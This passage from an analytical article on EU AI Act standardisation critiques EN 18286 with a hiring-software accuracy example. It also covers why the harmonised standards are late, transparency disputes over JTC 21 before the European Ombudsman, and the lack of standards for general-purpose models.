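One objection to EN 18286 is that a company can follow every clause and still sell a poor product. Suppose three companies make software that picks out qualified job applicants. Each tests its software on the same 1,000 applications, 200 of them from qualified people, and compares the result with a minimum it set for itself.

| Company | Its own minimum | Qualified applicants found | Result |
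|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 146 (73%) | Pass |
| B | 90% | 184 (92%) | Pass |
| C | 95% | 188 (94%) | Fail |

Company C has the best software but fails because it set itself a higher target than company A, which passes with the worst. All three companies may have run their tests exactly as the standard requires. A buyer who knows only that A and B follow EN 18286 can't tell which product is better.

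EN 18286 was not meant to do this job alone. Article 15 applies to company A whether or not it has a good quality system, and an authority can decide that finding 73% of qualified applicants isn't an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The quality system makes that decision easier because company A has to write down its minimum and its test conditions, so an inspector can repeat the test and ask why 70% was good enough. Without those records, the inspector might not know how the company had measured accuracy.

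A process standard also requires monitoring after sale, which could reveal that company B's software has got worse since employers changed their job adverts.

This reply justifies a process standard, but much of it depends on someone checking the records. Providers of hiring software can assess their own products, so nobody outside the company has to read the test plan before the software goes on sale. An authority that does question the 70% will also have to argue about what "appropriate" means without an accuracy standard to refer to. The objection will be weaker if prEN 18229-2 specifies how to measure accuracy, because the authority could then at least compare company A with its competitors. The compulsory statistical testing that Nessler and colleagues proposed would go further.

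No one has yet published evidence on whether providers that follow EN 18286 make more accurate or fairer systems. The standard has had legal effect only since October.

### Why the standards are late

The timetable was probably too short for any standards body. CEN and CENELEC had 23 months to deliver standards in ten areas, and the EU published the final Act with only nine months left. ISO and IEC normally give a single project up to 36 months just to reach the approval stage. The first standard finished, EN 18286, took 38 months from the original request.

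The order in which JTC 21 has finished its work supports another explanation, that the test methods weren't ready. The committee had the most to build on in quality management. In annexes to the quality management draft, it matched its clauses with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and it took some passages almost unchanged from the latter. It had no comparable standard to build on for testing any type of AI system for accuracy and robustness, because SC 42's documents on these properties cover only some types or don't set limits.

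Reaching consensus also takes time. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. More participants usually mean more comments to resolve and more people who can object. The emergency measures suggest that the two bodies saw this as a cause of the delay, since both the small drafting group and the option to skip a vote leave fewer occasions for disagreement. But the measures haven't achieved their purpose so far. With the bias draft only reaching public comment in October 2026, at least that standard is very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

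Experts are scarce as well. People who know how to test AI systems can usually earn more doing that than sitting on a committee. According to the European Commission, an EU programme covering all of information technology has paid more than 900 European standards experts a total of over €7 million, an average of roughly €7,800 each. The Commission has also given CEN and CENELEC grants, some of which can pay for outside experts where the committees lack skills. The October 2025 drafting group drew on people already working in JTC 21, so it could concentrate their effort but added no new expertise.

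The last explanation is that product standards have rarely covered fundamental rights. The AI Act is meant to protect rights such as non-discrimination and privacy as well as health and safety. For risks to these rights, CEN-CENELEC suggested in the draft that verification could include consulting the people affected, testing in real conditions, or a review by independent experts. These methods can all be useful, but two expert panels may reach different conclusions about the same hiring system. The draft also recommends consultation without requiring it, so two providers may collect very different evidence.

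Disputes about rights can't fully explain the delays, because the standards on logging and cybersecurity are also late, and these are much closer to ordinary engineering. The short timetable best explains why every standard missed the deadline. Disputes about rights and the lack of agreed test methods more plausibly affect which standards take longest.

The European Commission's review doesn't appear to have been the main cause of the delay. Early in 2025, about a dozen officials commented on all the drafts, and the Commission says its observers in JTC 21 try to catch legal problems before a standard is finished. In the past, such problems often surfaced only at the end and led to rejections. In the one case so far, the citation took effect 11 weeks after publication.

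### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees this work. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and that the public has a right to know who writes rules with legal effect. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and wanted consultants to name the clients they represent.

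The group had already asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's members and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that the responsible department had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

The claim about dominance is hard to check for the same reason. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned summary of the group's research, reports that 23 people (16%) in its sample of participants came from academia and 13 (9%) represented civil society. These shares are low, but they don't measure influence, because a company with one persuasive expert may change a draft more than a company with five silent ones. Minutes would help to show who proposed which wording.

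The wording of EN 18286 isn't good evidence of lobbying in JTC 21. The standard lets each provider choose its own metrics and limits, which suits companies, but NIST made the same choice in a text it wrote itself, and so did ISO and IEC.

Access to the texts is another problem. The German standards body sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 while the public enquiry was still open (DIN, 2026). A large company could easily afford this, but a small charity could spend over a thousand euros to follow all the drafts. Access also depends on the country, since the Greek standards body put CEN-CENELEC's full draft online for comment.

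In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the ruling left open whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. People who want to change a standard need information while the committee is still writing it, so the ruling helps them less than it helps companies that have to comply.

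The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. She announced this request on 27 November.

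The European Commission has defended itself partly by describing standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity" and saying that it can't dictate technical content. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament and the member states can object if the standard doesn't fully meet the law's requirements.

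CEN and CENELEC reply that inclusiveness has been a "defining feature" of the work. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness that runs workshops and surveys and publishes a newsletter. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The European consumer organisation ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

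These replies address the complaint about participation better than the complaint about secrecy. Outsiders can learn from a newsletter what stage a draft has reached, but not who argued for letting providers set their own limits. Publishing names and minutes would probably take little time, although some experts might speak less freely or need their employers' permission to take part. The emergency measures strengthen the case for openness, because a small group now does more of the drafting.

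### No request for general-purpose models

All the standards in JTC 21's programme for the Act are about high-risk systems. The Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Those duties have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards to support them, according to European Parliament Research.

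The Commission points these providers to a voluntary code of practice instead. It presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity. A code is easier to revise than a standard, which is useful while companies release new models every few weeks and testers still disagree about how to count an attempted attack. If the Commission requested a standard for these models now and it took as long as EN 18286, it would appear in early 2030.
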